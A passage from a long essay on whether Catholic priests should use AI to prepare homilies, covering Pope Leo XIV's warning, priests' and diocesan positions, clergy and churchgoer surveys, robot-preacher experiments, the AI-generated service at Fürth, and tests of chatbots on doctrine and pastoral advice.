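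As an experiment, he then asked ChatGPT what Louis J. Cameli had to say about synodality, the Catholic practice of bishops, clergy and lay people listening and deliberating together. He had published several articles on the subject. In about a minute, ChatGPT produced a three-page report with no hallucinations, which he thought summarised his work better than he could have. His case against AI homilies therefore rests on three features he thinks proclamation must have, not on inaccuracy.

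The first is that proclamation is **personal**. The preacher communicates the person of Jesus Christ, as one believer to another. Cameli appealed to Aquinas's phrase about handing on what one has contemplated, and to Saint Paul, who told the Corinthians that he was handing on what he had received. He also quoted the First Letter of John, which declares "what we have looked at and touched with our hands".

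Cameli has surprised, and perhaps dismayed, groups of priests by telling them that proclamation is also intimate. A preacher reveals himself at a deep level and tries to reach what is deepest in his listeners. Cameli thinks parishioners know by intuition whether a priest believes what he is saying, even if they could not describe his inner life.

Finally, it is **public**, because the word of God is meant for the whole world. The preacher has to make something intimate available to everyone, and Cameli called this a paradox that AI "cannot sustain".

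He did not explain why AI cannot sustain it. AI can easily make words public, so he presumably meant that it has nothing intimate to make public. In that case, his argument against AI depends mainly on the second mark. A priest could also take "self-disclosure" as permission to talk about himself, though Cameli may mean that a man's faith shows in how he talks about Christ.

Cameli applied this to parents, teachers, catechists and lay evangelizers as well as to priests. Only the priests need to be ordained, so Cameli, unlike Morin, does not need the comparison with the sacraments. A mother who asked a chatbot to explain to her son why she prays would be giving up the personal and intimate part of the answer, however good the explanation was. This broadens Leo's claim, but it also means that sharing faith does not distinguish a homily from a conversation at bedtime. Including evangelizers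 also means that proclamation is not always between two believers, since many of the people they speak to do not believe.

The Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith gave similar priority to personal faith in October. Its *Venite ad me* (2026) presents the passing on of faith as an encounter in which Christ comes close to people in the circumstances of their lives. It mainly concerns fostering an experience of faith (faith as act), which the office thought should come before orderly teaching of doctrine (faith as content). The office called the text a set of "considerations" and left the matter open to further study, so the text supports Cameli's position but does not settle the question.

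### Delivery and preparation

A priest who delivers a homily drafted by AI is still physically present. His people can see and hear him, and he can notice if one of them is crying. Leo nevertheless asked priests not to prepare homilies this way, so whatever he thought such homilies lack must come from the preparation or from the priest's life before it.

A priest's bodily life affects what he has to say. When he takes Communion to the sick, he may hear from a widow who is furious with God, and he will probably read Sunday's Gospel differently because of her. He is also mortal. In *AI doesn't die — and that makes all the difference*, an article published on All Souls' Day, Cameli pointed out that AI lacks death, which he considers distinctively human. He cited the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who described human existence as "being towards death".

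Together with Morin's question about laying down a life, this suggests another reason for a priest to write his own homilies. A priest who spends Friday evening writing one gives his parishioners hours of his life, whereas a language model gives up nothing. The reason holds even if the parishioners would hear no difference in the text, much as people value a meal because a friend cooked it.

But a priest could also give the hours that AI saves him to the sick. Pauline's *AI and Preaching GUIDE* (2026), which offers Catholic preachers sample prompts for chatbots, recommends wise use of AI partly because it can "free more time for prayer and presence". If a priest saved three hours on a draft and spent them at the hospital, someone who values embodied ministry might have to approve. Leo would probably doubt that this happens often, given his description of the priest who stays at home on the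 internet while others visit. Whether drafting with AI helps embodied ministry depends on what each priest does with the time he saves.

### Print, broadcasts and recordings

Cameli's best text about bodily experience is the First Letter of John, whose writer claimed to have touched what he was proclaiming. His readers, however, could not touch him. If his letter and Paul's letters proclaimed the faith, as Christians believe they did, then a person can proclaim it without being physically present. It may still matter that the writer had a life and a faith of his own to draw on.

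The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith also relied on the possibility of bearing witness to faith in writing. Bishops had sent it personal testimonies from people who found or rediscovered faith as adults, and it printed many of them in the last chapter of *Venite ad me*.

Pauline presents AI as the latest in a series of technologies that includes the printing press, microphones and livestreams. The earlier ones all transmit words that somebody has already chosen, while a language model helps choose them, so a priest can consistently accept a livestream and refuse an AI draft. Father Thomas Dailey, in a column on Leo's 2026 message about communication, quoted the Pope's wish for "faces and voices to speak for people again". A livestream provides a face and a voice, but so does a priest reading an AI draft aloud, so Leo must want more than these from a preacher.

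Broadcasting also shows how preaching differs from the sacraments. A sick woman who watches Mass on television can hear the whole homily, and it may do her as much good as it does the people in church, but someone still has to bring her Communion. Morin's demand for an encounter in the flesh suits Communion well, but if he applied it as strictly to preaching, he would have to say that she had heard only a disembodied gospel.

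Recordings are a harder case. People still watch Fulton Sheen, an American bishop famous for his radio and television talks, who died in 1979. He cannot know anything about them or adapt what he says to their troubles, so they miss the closeness that Pope Francis wanted from a homily. But most Catholics would say he was sharing his faith when he made the recordings, and many would say he still does whenever someone plays one.

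Leo has encouraged some uses of AI in spreading the Gospel. In a message to a conference in Rome in November 2025, three months before he spoke to the priests, he said that AI should support the Church's mission (Catholic News Service, *Pope Leo XIV urges Catholic technologists to spread the Gospel with AI*). A year later, the head of a Catholic AI company went further, saying that AI could be "one of the greatest vehicles for evangelization in history" (Shiner, 2026, *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*). The executive has a commercial interest in this prediction, but it is reasonable when applied to explaining what the faith teaches, since a chatbot can explain the creed at any hour to someone who would never approach a priest. Leo can welcome that and still tell his priests to write their own homilies, because he wanted their parishioners to meet a man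 who believes the creed as well as have it explained to them.

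## Where priests draw the line on using AI

Leo XIV had different uses of AI in mind when he encouraged it in November 2025 and when he warned against it the following February. His November message went to the Builders AI Forum, a two-day meeting at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome with about 200 registrants, including engineers, investors, media producers and bishops. According to Catholic News Service, Leo had never before linked AI so directly to the Church's missionary work. He asked participants to "place technology at the service of evangelization". His examples, which did not include homilies, were algorithms for Catholic education, tools for health care and creative platforms that tell the Christian story.

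Matthew Sanders, a Catholic AI developer who helped to organise the forum, made a similar distinction. He told the agency that developers were starting to use AI to teach the truth of the faith, but that there was "more to the faith than just imparting truth". He wanted to know how to get people from the chatbot into a parish.

A priest preparing a homily looks things up, which software does well, and works out what he himself has to say to his people. Leo didn't define "prepare", so priests have had to decide for themselves how much AI help is too much. The uses they discuss range from finding a reference, to outlining, editing and translating, to having a chatbot write the whole text.

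### Looking things up

On the feast of Saint Joseph, Alberto Figueroa, the bishop of Arecibo in Puerto Rico, was in Santo Domingo for a regional gathering of the Latin American and Caribbean bishops' council when he learned, minutes before Mass, that he was to preach. A priest saw his consternation and offered to have AI prepare a homily on the saint. Figueroa thought the priest was joking, because he hadn't known AI could do that. When he realized the offer was serious, he "absolutely refused". He then used AI to review *Patris Corde*, Pope Francis's letter on Saint Joseph. He said that, with the help of the Holy Spirit, he preached "quite acceptably".

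He told the story to ACI Prensa, a Spanish-language Catholic news agency, which asked him and six priests, most of them Spanish, about Leo's advice. Martínez-Bordiú (2026) reported their answers in *Preach from the heart, not with AI-generated homilies, priest says*. Figueroa distinguished looking for "a reference, a text, or up-to-date information" from relying on AI for something that takes personal effort and prayer.

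Figueroa had no time for the several days of preparation that the Congregation for Divine Worship recommends, so his limit on AI cannot have been meant to protect lengthy preparation. He presumably drew on what he already believed and remembered about Joseph, and chose the words himself. His use of AI still carried some risk. If he asked for a summary of the letter, he relied on the software to select the main points, and with Mass about to begin he could hardly have checked them against the text.

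Ignacio Amorós, a priest known for evangelising online, was warier of AI even for research. He agreed that it can find biblical passages and pull ideas together in seconds, which saves a priest from going through books. But he found "something sacred" in searching, reading and reflecting, because the effort makes room for God to impress his own ideas on the preacher's heart. He said that a priest who hands the entire search to an algorithm misses an intimate conversation with the Lord that should come before the homily.

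If Amorós is right, even a small use of AI can do harm. A priest might lose more by skipping an afternoon of reading the prophets than by letting software tidy his paragraphs. But Catholics have long used tools to shorten the search. Dominican friars compiled a concordance, an index to the words of the Latin Bible, in the thirteenth century, and few people would say that owning one makes a priest pray less. Amorós's word "entire" probably marks a sensible limit. A priest who finds a verse in two seconds can still spend an hour on the chapter around it, though he may be less likely to.

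Amorós also cited his own preaching, in which he had sometimes felt that God wanted him to mention a detail he thought unimportant. The detail proved to be exactly what people needed to hear, and the message went viral. At other times he learned after Mass that someone in the pews had desperately needed what he had just said. He calls these events "God-incidences" and believes no technology will ever replicate them.

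The experience tells us little about AI, though many believers will recognise it. In a full church, a remark about grief or forgiveness will often reach someone who badly needs it, whoever wrote it. A Catholic who credits God with the timing has no obvious reason to think God could not time a borrowed sentence just as well. The viral message is also an awkward example, given what Leo told the priests of Rome about followers and likes.

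### Outlines, edits and translations

Alfonso Peña, who serves at Seville's cathedral, accepted AI as a source of ideas and even inspiration. He did not think it could replace the priest's "pastoral discernment or spiritual experience", and he said that preaching needs "a concrete knowledge of the community one serves". Leo had begun his answer to Giacomo Pavanello with the same point. That knowledge is useful for testing an outline. A chatbot asked for three points on the prodigal son will produce three reasonable ones, but only someone who knows the parish can see that the second will hurt a couple whose son has not come home.

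Ricky Manalo, a Paulist priest, gave much more detailed permission in *Forming Hearts and Voices for the Word* (2026), the Pauline guide to AI and preaching published in the same month as Leo's remark. The guide includes sample prompts for several stages of preparation. While studying, a priest might ask for a summary of Leo's letter on love for the poor, or for echoes between a Eucharistic prayer and the readings for the second Sunday of Lent. After writing the homily, he might ask how young Catholics "navigating doubt and faith" would hear it, or how long it would take to deliver in a large cathedral. He can also ask for a translation from Spanish into English, or for short Spanish summaries to insert for a mostly English-speaking congregation. The web version, Pauline Media Studies' *AI and Preaching*, includes a prompt for finding where listeners' attention might falter.

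None of these prompts is for having a chatbot write a homily, and all those that deal with a homily are meant for a priest who already has one. Manalo also wants him to pray first. Before asking the chatbot for ideas, the priest should name, "without typing", what in the readings most unsettles, challenges or consoles him. Francis recommended much the same exercise in 2013.

Manalo told preachers to remain the "primary author, editor, and moral conscience of the message". The word "primary" leaves room for a second author, and Manalo expects some of the machine's wording to survive. He tells priests to review every generated line and to rewrite any helpful phrase aloud in their own voice before keeping it. He also tells them to ask themselves whether they would preach the text without hesitation if someone asked where it came from, a test they can apply without a theory of authorship.

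In the guide, Manalo warns against putting unpublished texts into AI systems, but he contradicts this in his prompts for reviewing a homily, which require the priest to paste in one he has not yet preached. Perhaps he meant other people's unpublished work. Still, a homily may mention a parishioner's illness or a family quarrel, and in that case a priest would do well to apply the warning to his own homily.

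Translation looks like the easiest of these uses to defend, since the priest has already done the thinking. But a priest who barely speaks the language cannot meet Manalo's requirement to check every line. He can ask a parishioner to read the translation first, and he would also learn more about how it sounds that way than from another prompt.

### Full drafts

Francisco Javier Bronchalo, a priest of the diocese of Getafe in Spain, told Martínez-Bordiú that priests should not ask ChatGPT for a homily or a personal testimony, because doing so "impoverishes the word we offer to the faithful". Fernando Gallego, a founder of a platform for young Catholics, thought AI would always be inferior to a consistent and authentic priest who preaches from his own experience.

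Mario Fernández Torres, a priest from Madrid, was more accommodating. He urged priests to take a text to prayer, make it more personal, and then use "supernatural intelligence", his name for the Holy Spirit, to give it pastoral life. He seems to accept that the prayer can come after the text is written, even if AI wrote it, whereas Manalo would have the priest pray before he opens the chatbot. The order could matter a good deal if Amorós is right about how God gives a preacher ideas, since a priest who starts with a finished text will probably pray about its ideas and might never discover what he would have said without it.

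Gallego compared AI with a good priest. On America Magazine's podcast in July 2026, Brendan McGuire, the Silicon Valley pastor, compared it with one who will "just get up and give it". His remark could be literal advice for that priest to ask ChatGPT or Claude, but it works at least as well as a rebuke, since the priest could spend time on his homily instead. According to the episode's title, McGuire would explain "how and how not to" use AI for homilies, so he evidently accepts some help and sees limits to it.

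He wants other priests to learn about AI. In September he told the clergy of Los Angeles to "not sit on the sidelines", in a talk on how AI models work, how and when they can help in ministry, and whether they might wipe out humanity (Cisneros, 2026, *Silicon Valley's Fr. Brendan McGuire tells LA priests to engage with AI*).

McGuire has advised Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge of Claude. His author page at the National Catholic Reporter lists a book, *The Soul of AI*, and an article whose headline credits Anthropic with holding a "moral line" by refusing the Pentagon. But he is not simply a promoter. Mares found him sceptical that the industry can regulate itself and worried about pressure from investors. Saying that a chatbot preaches better than a man who hasn't prepared is also only faint praise.

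Tanya Rybarczyk, a Catholic laywoman with graduate training in pastoral ministry, linked to McGuire's episode when she objected to priests using AI. In *AI homilies highlight the need to expand preaching roles* (2026), an article for U.S. Catholic, she recalled that more than twenty years earlier her parish gave her a few minutes after the Gospel to introduce herself as a new Catholic. She used them to connect her path to faith with the story of doubting Thomas, and didn't know that preaching broke the rules. Since then she has seldom had a chance to use her voice in the liturgy. She asked why priests may turn to a bot, which is "also unordained", for help with homilies, but not to the women who make up more than half the Church.

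A canon lawyer could answer that the rule covers only who delivers the homily, but that would strengthen Rybarczyk's complaint about preparation. If a priest may take suggestions from a chatbot, he may also take them from a woman in his parish who has a faith to share, has studied theology and has prayed over the same readings. Rybarczyk also objects to reducing a community's pain and hopes to a series of prompts. That criticism applies to Manalo's suggestion about young Catholics in doubt, since most priests could find one and ask.

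### Morin's commentaries

Jim Morin, the seminary teacher who refuses to use chatbots, accepts that priests use biblical commentaries, theological books, podcasts and even other homilies they find online. He argues that AI replaces the priest's own activity, whereas these sources do not "produce or modify homilies". They give the priest information or insight that he must pray over, wrestle with and digest, so the homily still comes from his heart. They may also bring him into "a kind of remote communion with their authors".

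One reply is that a priest can digest a draft too, as Augustine's preacher did with a sermon he had memorised. Fernández Torres seems to have something like this in mind, and Leo's claim about what AI lacks doesn't rule it out.

Morin's list makes his distinction between informing a homily and producing one harder to maintain. A priest can read an online homily aloud on Sunday without digesting it, while a chatbot that explains a Greek verb only supplies information. The distinction therefore depends on how a priest uses a source, and nearly every source allows both uses. Morin partly concedes this when he writes that perhaps a priest could use AI as he uses a commentary, without slowly giving up his vocation to preach as an act of love, though he doubts it.

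His brief reason for the doubt is that "Power and comfort have long been the enemies of the priesthood." Another reason is that a chatbot's draft needs less changing than somebody else's homily. If the homily mentions another town's flood or last year's election, the priest has to change it, which makes him think about his own people. A chatbot will adapt the text to his parish, his favourite saints and his usual length, so he has less need to stop and think. This is a reason to expect that many priests won't digest the draft, though it doesn't show that they can't.

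The word "modify" is also stricter than it first appears, because it would exclude a chatbot that only shortens a homily. A friend who tells a priest to cut the second page is modifying the homily too, and Morin presumably doesn't object to that. He would probably say that the friend loves the priest and the parish. That is a good reason to prefer the friend's help, but not much of a reason to reject the same cut when a chatbot suggests it.

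| Use of AI | Who accepts it | Who refuses or limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or reviewing a text | Figueroa, Amorós, Manalo | Amorós, if AI does the whole search; Morin |
| Ideas and outlines | Peña; Manalo, after prayer | Morin |
| Editing and timing | Manalo | Morin |
| Translating | Manalo, if the priest checks it | Morin, by implication |
| Writing the full draft | Fernández Torres, apparently, if prayer follows; McGuire, as better than no preparation | Figueroa, Bronchalo, Cameli, Morin |

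Antonio Torres, a Trinitarian priest whom Martínez-Bordiú also interviewed, encouraged priests to use AI "within its proper bounds" but did not say what those bounds were. He did say that priests must meditate and pray over a homily with their community's situation in mind.

### Diocesan rules

Some bishops have set general rules for AI, but few American dioceses had published a policy when The Pillar, a Catholic news site, compared them in August 2026. The published policies usually required a person to review what AI produced and kept confidential information out of AI tools. The Pillar's account includes no rule specifically for homilies, so a priest has to work out how the general rules apply to his preaching.

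The Diocese of Biloxi, in Mississippi, has one of the stricter policies. It allows AI for proofreading, summarising and preliminary research, but only with a supervisor's express permission. It bans using AI to generate first drafts and requires labels showing how AI contributed to a work. The Pillar described these as rules for employees, but the diocese's *DECREE OF PROMULGATION* (2025) also told clergy to become familiar with the policy, which took effect on 1 January 2026. If the policy covers homilies, a priest in Biloxi may, with permission, have AI check his spelling, but he may not ask it for a draft. It is less clear how he would label a homily, since it is spoken, but he could mention the help from the pulpit or in the bulletin.

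The Archdiocese of Los Angeles' *Artificial Intelligence and the Use of Generative AI* applies to everyone who works, volunteers or ministers on archdiocesan business. They may use AI "to assist in work and ministry" if they check its accuracy and do not let it replace human discernment. These conditions do not forbid using AI for a first draft, so a Los Angeles priest who asks a chatbot for a homily and revises it carefully could reasonably think that he has complied. A priest in Biloxi who did the same would probably have broken his diocese's rule.

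Other dioceses base their limits on subject matter. Orange, in California, allows AI for liturgical planning, teaching materials and parish bulletins, though Morin wanted to keep it out of bulletins. The diocese does not allow AI to "make moral, ethical, or theological decisions". Denver permits AI for brainstorming and for drafting emails and lesson plans, but forbids relying on it for moral, pastoral or theological decisions. A homily involves many such decisions, for example whether to tell a grieving parish that suffering has a purpose. Under either policy, the priest would have to make these decisions himself, even if a chatbot wrote some of the sentences.

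In Brazil, Archbishop Josafá Menezes da Silva of Aracaju was mainly concerned about faked images and voices. He forbade anyone to use AI to simulate a bishop, priest or deacon giving a speech he never gave, according to Narjara's *Brazil archbishop establishes rules for use of AI in archdiocesan communications*. This ban doesn't cover an AI-drafted homily that a priest actually delivers. The archbishop also required a label on any AI-generated content, especially where it could affect how people perceive reality. This rule might apply to a homily in which a priest seems to speak from his own experience but doesn't. But the nine uses he approved, such as backgrounds, colours and layouts, suggest that he was thinking of posters and videos.

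The American bishops' national statements on AI have not set rules for preachers. The USCCB's *Joint Letter on Artificial Intelligence Principles and Priorities* (2025), for example, asked Congress to regulate AI.

### How many priests use it

ACI Prensa's interviews with seven men cannot establish how common AI-drafted homilies are. A journalist chose the men, and they described their own habits and opinions under their own names, shortly after the Pope had advised against the practice. A priest who regularly preaches AI-written homilies has good reasons not to tell a Catholic news agency. Martínez-Bordiú found that all seven considered AI a potentially useful tool that can never replace grace. This is good evidence of what clergy are comfortable saying in public. The best evidence of what they do in private is probably the unnamed Santo Domingo priest's offer of an AI homily to a bishop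 as a favour.

Catholic journalists have the impression that the use of AI to prepare homilies is growing. Three months before Leo's remark, Blanco (2025) wrote in *H.I. (Homiletic Intelligence)* that AI had become a tool for priests preparing sermons. Martínez-Bordiú thought its use for homilies was beginning to spread among some clergy.

Barna Group, an American research firm, surveyed senior Protestant clergy online in 2024. It found that 12% were comfortable using AI to write sermons and 43% saw its merits for preparation and research, according to Michigan Public's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons* (2025). Later figures are higher, but they come second-hand from a newsletter. five4faith's *The Ghost(writer) in the Machine* cited a 2025 report in which 64% of preaching pastors used AI somewhere in their sermon preparation, and a Barna finding that about a quarter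 of American pastors were writing or editing sermons with it.

These numbers may not carry over to Catholic priests, whose working week is different. A columnist for the Episcopal Diocese of West Missouri discussed a rule of thumb that a preacher should prepare for an hour for every minute he speaks. The columnist calculated that this would take 40 to 45 hours a week in churches where the sermon is the main part of the service. A Catholic homily is usually much shorter, so AI would save less time on each one, but a priest with several parishes may have less time to begin with. The columnist also mentions a pastor who uses AI for "first-pass research and phrasing" and says this lets him visit more people in hospital. So at least one preacher reports using the saved time as Manalo recommends, though the only evidence is his own account.

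The survey questions also group very different behaviour together. The newsletter describes a Lutheran pastor who gave ChatGPT the week's reading and got a 900-word sermon in under thirty seconds. She was impressed but didn't preach it. If asked whether she had ever used AI to write a sermon, she could truthfully say yes, as could a priest who prints one out every Saturday night. Figueroa, who refused an AI homily outright, would have to say he had used AI in preparing to preach. To learn how many priests do what Leo warned against, researchers would have to ask what the AI wrote, how much of it the priest kept, and what he did with it before Sunday.

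## How listeners respond to preaching by machines

Leo XIV told the priests of Rome that people want to see their priests' faith. Researchers can partly test this claim by comparing how people respond to human and machine preachers. Most of the evidence comes from outside the Catholic Church, and the best-known experiments predate ChatGPT.

### Robot preachers in Kyoto and Singapore

In 2019 Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto more than 400 years old, introduced Mindar, a robot preacher that looks like the Buddhist deity of mercy. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) reports three studies. The first was a survey of visitors to Kodaiji, the second took place in a Taoist temple in Singapore, and the third was conducted online.

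| Study | Participants | Measure | Human preacher or author | Robot or AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | 398 visitors | Gave any of a 1,000-yen payment to the temple | 80% | 68% |
| Singapore | 239 visitors | Amount given from a 5-dollar payment | Baseline | About 27% less |
| Online | 274 Christians | Expected religious commitment, from 1 to 10 | 6.41 | 5.41 |

In Kyoto, research assistants surveyed visitors outside two neighbouring halls, one with the robot preacher Mindar and one with a human preacher. They paid each visitor about eight US dollars for filling in the survey, then invited them to donate some or all of it to the temple. Visitors who had heard Mindar were less likely to give anything than those who had heard the human, but about as many in each group gave the whole amount. Visitors also rated the human preacher as more credible, at 3.51 on a five-point scale against 3.12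 for Mindar.

The researchers did not assign visitors to the halls at random, and 62% of those who heard the human preacher believed in God, compared with 39% of those who heard Mindar. The sermons also differed, and only Mindar's had special effects. The gap in giving barely shrank when the researchers adjusted for earlier donations and religious beliefs, but the audiences may have differed in ways the survey didn't cover.

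The gap was widest among visitors who thought highly of human preachers, for whom the odds of giving anything after hearing Mindar were about a quarter of the odds after hearing a human. Among visitors who found human preachers less credible, the type of preacher made almost no difference. This pattern fits Leo's remark quite well.

In Singapore, the researchers randomly assigned each day a robot or a human preacher. Both preached the same sermon, drawn from two chapters of the *Tao Te Ching*, so a difference in content cannot explain the results. Visitors who heard the robot gave less, were less willing to hand out flyers for the temple and were slightly less inclined to pass on the sermon's message. The size of the flyer effect is unclear because the published odds ratio of 0.73 does not match the coefficient, which implies about 0.52.

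The Singapore study lasted only two weeks. Since the researchers randomised days rather than individual visitors, a few unusual days could account for part of the difference, and their analysis did not allow for this.

Visitors rated the robot more than a point less credible than the human preacher, and they also thought less of the temple on the days it used the robot. In the researchers' statistical model, visitors' lower opinion of the temple, not of the preacher, accounted for the fall in donations. If the same is true of parishes, people who learn that their priest relies on AI might lose trust in the parish as well as in him.

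### One sermon with two labels

For the online study, lead researcher Joshua Conrad Jackson wrote a sermon. The team told some participants that a preacher had written it and others that an AI program had. They asked everyone to imagine hearing it at their own place of worship and to say how committed they would feel to their church and to Christianity. They also asked whether participants would consider donating or telling others about the faith.

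Everyone read the same words, so the one-point gap came from what participants believed about the author. It does not measure how well AI writes sermons. In other respects, this study comes closest to testing an AI-drafted homily, because participants could picture their own pastor reading the text aloud, whereas in the temples a robot replaced the preacher.

Participants rated the AI author's credibility at 4.40 out of 10, compared with 7.55 for the human author, and its capacity to think and feel at 3.28, compared with 8.57. The loss of commitment they expected was modest next to those gaps, at roughly 0.4 of a standard deviation. This is not surprising, since most people's commitment to a church rests on much more than one sermon. Participants were also predicting their feelings, and they might react differently in an actual service.

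### Costly signs of belief

Jackson and his colleagues explain their results with a theory about how people decide whom to learn from. Anyone can say a blue mushroom is safe to eat, but a man who eats one in front of others is more convincing, because he would be foolish to eat it if he didn't believe it was safe. Psychologists call such acts credibility-enhancing displays. Religious examples include fasting, frequent prayer and priestly celibacy, which would be pointless for someone who thought the religion was false.

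Jackson and colleagues argue that a robot cannot make such a display because it has no beliefs and feels no loss. One of their questions about credibility was whether the preacher believed the sermon's message. This is close to what Leo said parishioners look for, and closer still to Paul VI's remark that people listen more willingly to witnesses than to teachers.

However, the theory is about what persuades people, whether or not the religion is true. It would apply equally to a Buddhist monk, a Catholic priest and a successful fraud. The researchers also varied the preacher or the label, not credibility itself, so their evidence that credibility caused the differences is indirect. In the online study, participants found the AI less likeable, which seemed to explain part of the effect.

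The theory supports Leo's advice about preparing homilies less than it supports his remark about what people want to see. A priest who uses an AI draft is still celibate, and he still gets up at night to visit the dying. His parishioners can see these signs of belief whoever wrote his text. If the theory is right, replacing the priest with a machine should do much more damage than giving him an AI draft, especially in a parish that has known him for years.

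### Experiments on advice, messages and news

More recent experiments have tested AI-written text in other settings where sincerity matters. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), researchers showed participants relationship advice written by a human or an AI, and varied separately which of the two the label named as the author. Participants rated the AI-written advice higher for overall quality, for understanding the person's situation and for concern to help, regardless of the label.

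The online sermon study could not have found this, because it used only one text. If the result carried over to preaching, parishioners might prefer the wording of an AI homily and still expect less of any homily labelled as AI. The wording could then improve their opinion of an AI sermon while the label lowered it, and a single comparison between an openly AI-written sermon and a priest's own would not separate the two effects.

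*The illusion of empathy* examined how people's opinion of a message changes once they learn who wrote it. Participants' average rating of the message's authenticity fell from 3.78 to 2.08 when they learned that AI had written it, and almost as far, from 3.80 to 2.15, when they learned that a stranger had. It rose from 3.83 to 4.35 when they learned that the author was a friend.

Only 40 people rated the message in the AI condition, but the comparison with the stranger suggests that people may object as much to words from someone with no connection to them as to words from a machine. This supports Leo's advice that a priest should get to know his people. It also suggests that parishioners might be just as disappointed to learn that their priest had downloaded a stranger's homily, even if the stranger was devout.

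People don't always rate a text lower when it is credited to AI. *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, a systematic review of 47 studies, found that crediting news to AI usually had no effect on its credibility, or an effect that depended on the circumstances. Someone reading a football report mainly wants the right score and has little reason to care whether the writer loves football. A homily is more like a personal message, so the sharp fall in authenticity is probably a better guide to how listeners would respond. But none of these three publications tested sermons, so they make the robot preacher results more plausible without confirming them.

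### The service at Fürth

In June 2023 more than 300 people filled St Paul's church in Fürth, Bavaria, for a Lutheran service generated almost entirely by ChatGPT, held as part of a national Protestant convention. People began queuing an hour beforehand. Grieshaber reports in *Can a chatbot preach a good sermon?* that the theologian Jonas Simmerlein told the chatbot it was a preacher at the convention and asked it what a service would look like. Simmerlein estimated that about 98% of the service came from the machine.

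Four avatars led the 40-minute service from a screen above the altar. The sermon was about leaving the past behind, overcoming the fear of death and trusting in Jesus Christ. People laughed when an expressionless avatar told them they must pray and go to church regularly to keep their faith, and the avatar could not respond. Some people filmed the service, while others would not say the Lord's Prayer aloud along with it.

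Heiderose Schmidt, who works in IT, arrived excited but liked the service less as it went on. She said there was "no heart and no soul", and that the avatars spoke so fast and monotonously that she found it hard to concentrate. Marc Jansen, a Lutheran pastor who had brought a group of teenagers, was pleasantly surprised by how well it worked, but he missed the emotion and spirituality he considers essential when he writes his own sermons.

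Much of Schmidt's complaint was about delivery. Engineers can improve that, and a believing priest can also speak too fast in a flat voice. Jansen's criticism is closer to Leo's concern. Simmerlein came closer still when he told Grieshaber that a pastor lives with her congregation and buries its dead, whereas AI "does not know the congregation".

Simmerlein also surveyed the people who came. *Sacred Meets Synthetic* (Simmerlein, 2024) says most responses were sceptical, but some participants reported spiritual experiences. Respondents' main concerns included the technology's limits, the replacement of humans, bias in the chatbot's theology and a lack of personality and emotion. Simmerlein was studying a service he had created himself. His respondents had also chosen to attend a much-publicised experiment, so they may have been more curious about AI than an ordinary congregation.

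A church in Austin, Texas, held its own AI-generated service later that year. The congregation was glad to have tried it but not keen to make it a habit, according to UM News' *Artificial intelligence and church*. Online reactions were harsher. Perera and Athukorala (2025), in *AI in the House of God*, analysed YouTube comments on AI-led worship, including services in Germany and Texas, and found strong opposition. Some commenters appealed to biblical prophecy, and others said that AI has no soul. People who comment on a video may never have sat through the service, and those with strong opinions are more likely to comment.

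### What churchgoers tell pollsters

American Protestants are almost evenly divided about pastors who use AI to prepare sermons. In a Lifeway Research survey, 44% of churchgoers saw nothing wrong with it and 43% disagreed, according to Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026). Acts Social reported that Lifeway polled 1,200 churchgoers online in September 2025. Among those who attended at least four times a month, 42% saw nothing wrong with it, compared with 48% of those who attended less often. Like the surveys of clergy, the question did not distinguish between minor help from AI and a full draft written by it.

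Other polls also show both trust and unease. Barna Group found in November 2025 that 34% of practising Christians in the United States considered AI's spiritual advice as trustworthy as a pastor's, according to Christianity Daily. But large majorities of Christians worried that AI would misinterpret scripture, replace God or undermine spiritual leaders, and Barna concluded that they had not made up their minds.

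In another survey, a third of American Christians thought AI was at least as good as people at writing Bible-based sermons, but 86% of respondents preferred a human for spiritual counselling, according to Christian Daily's *A third of US Christians believe AI is better or equal*. Many people apparently think of a sermon partly as a text, which a machine might write well, and of counselling as time with another person. Leo wanted priests to bring more of that personal contact to their sermons.

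### How well current models handle doctrine and advice

AI might be good at explaining doctrine or advising people in trouble even if it cannot be a witness. Chao (2026), in *When AI Is Your Pastor*, tested this with 120 invented situations and 14 models current in spring 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Some situations were about basic beliefs such as the Trinity, others about matters on which churches disagree, and others about grief, abuse, addiction or self-harm. In one, a user feels unsafe with a spouse who appeals to the church's teaching on submission.

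Chao ran the models first without special guidance, then with instructions to reason openly, cite only what they could support and recommend human help when someone might be in danger. Three other AI models scored the answers out of 100.

| What the judges scored | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Christian doctrine | 84.5 | 88.0 |
| Disputes between churches | 88.7 | 91.4 |
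| Pastoral situations | 85.7 | 92.3 |
| Referring people to human help | 85.9 | 96.7 |

The models did well on both doctrine and pastoral advice, and all of them improved with guidance. Without guidance, the judges found 25 answers that failed to recommend help when it was needed, a mistake that could lead to a death in pastoral work. These were about 1% of all the unguided answers, but many of the questions did not call for a referral, so the failure rate must have been higher among those that did.

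The scores are probably too high. Chao had GPT-5.4 play five reviewers from different traditions, including Roman Catholicism, and they scored the answers about nine points lower on average. Human theologians had not yet checked the scoring. The benchmark also ranks doctrines in a Protestant way, treating the Eucharist and ordination as secondary, although it scores answers to Catholics' questions by Catholic teaching.

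Two other tests in 2026 found problems that an average score can hide. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that researchers in a multi-university project found chatbots urged users to discuss life's challenges with parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not with a pastor, rabbi or imam. Matthew Sanders hoped people would go from the chatbot to a parish, but a chatbot that never mentions a priest does little to get them there.

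Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, had a simulated user ask 20 models for advice about changing religion. On average, the models encouraged joining Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith or Sikhism more than leaving them, and were less favourable to atheism and Jehovah's Witnesses, though the pattern varied between models. The average result is no evidence that any of the models believes in Catholicism, even if a Catholic might welcome it.

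None of these tests asked a model to preach, and Leo's argument does not depend on how well AI scores on them.

### Homilies without a label

The robot preacher studies depended on people knowing, or believing, that a machine was involved. If a priest doesn't mention that he used an AI draft, his parishioners will normally assume that the words are his, and the penalty that Jackson's team found for an AI label should disappear.

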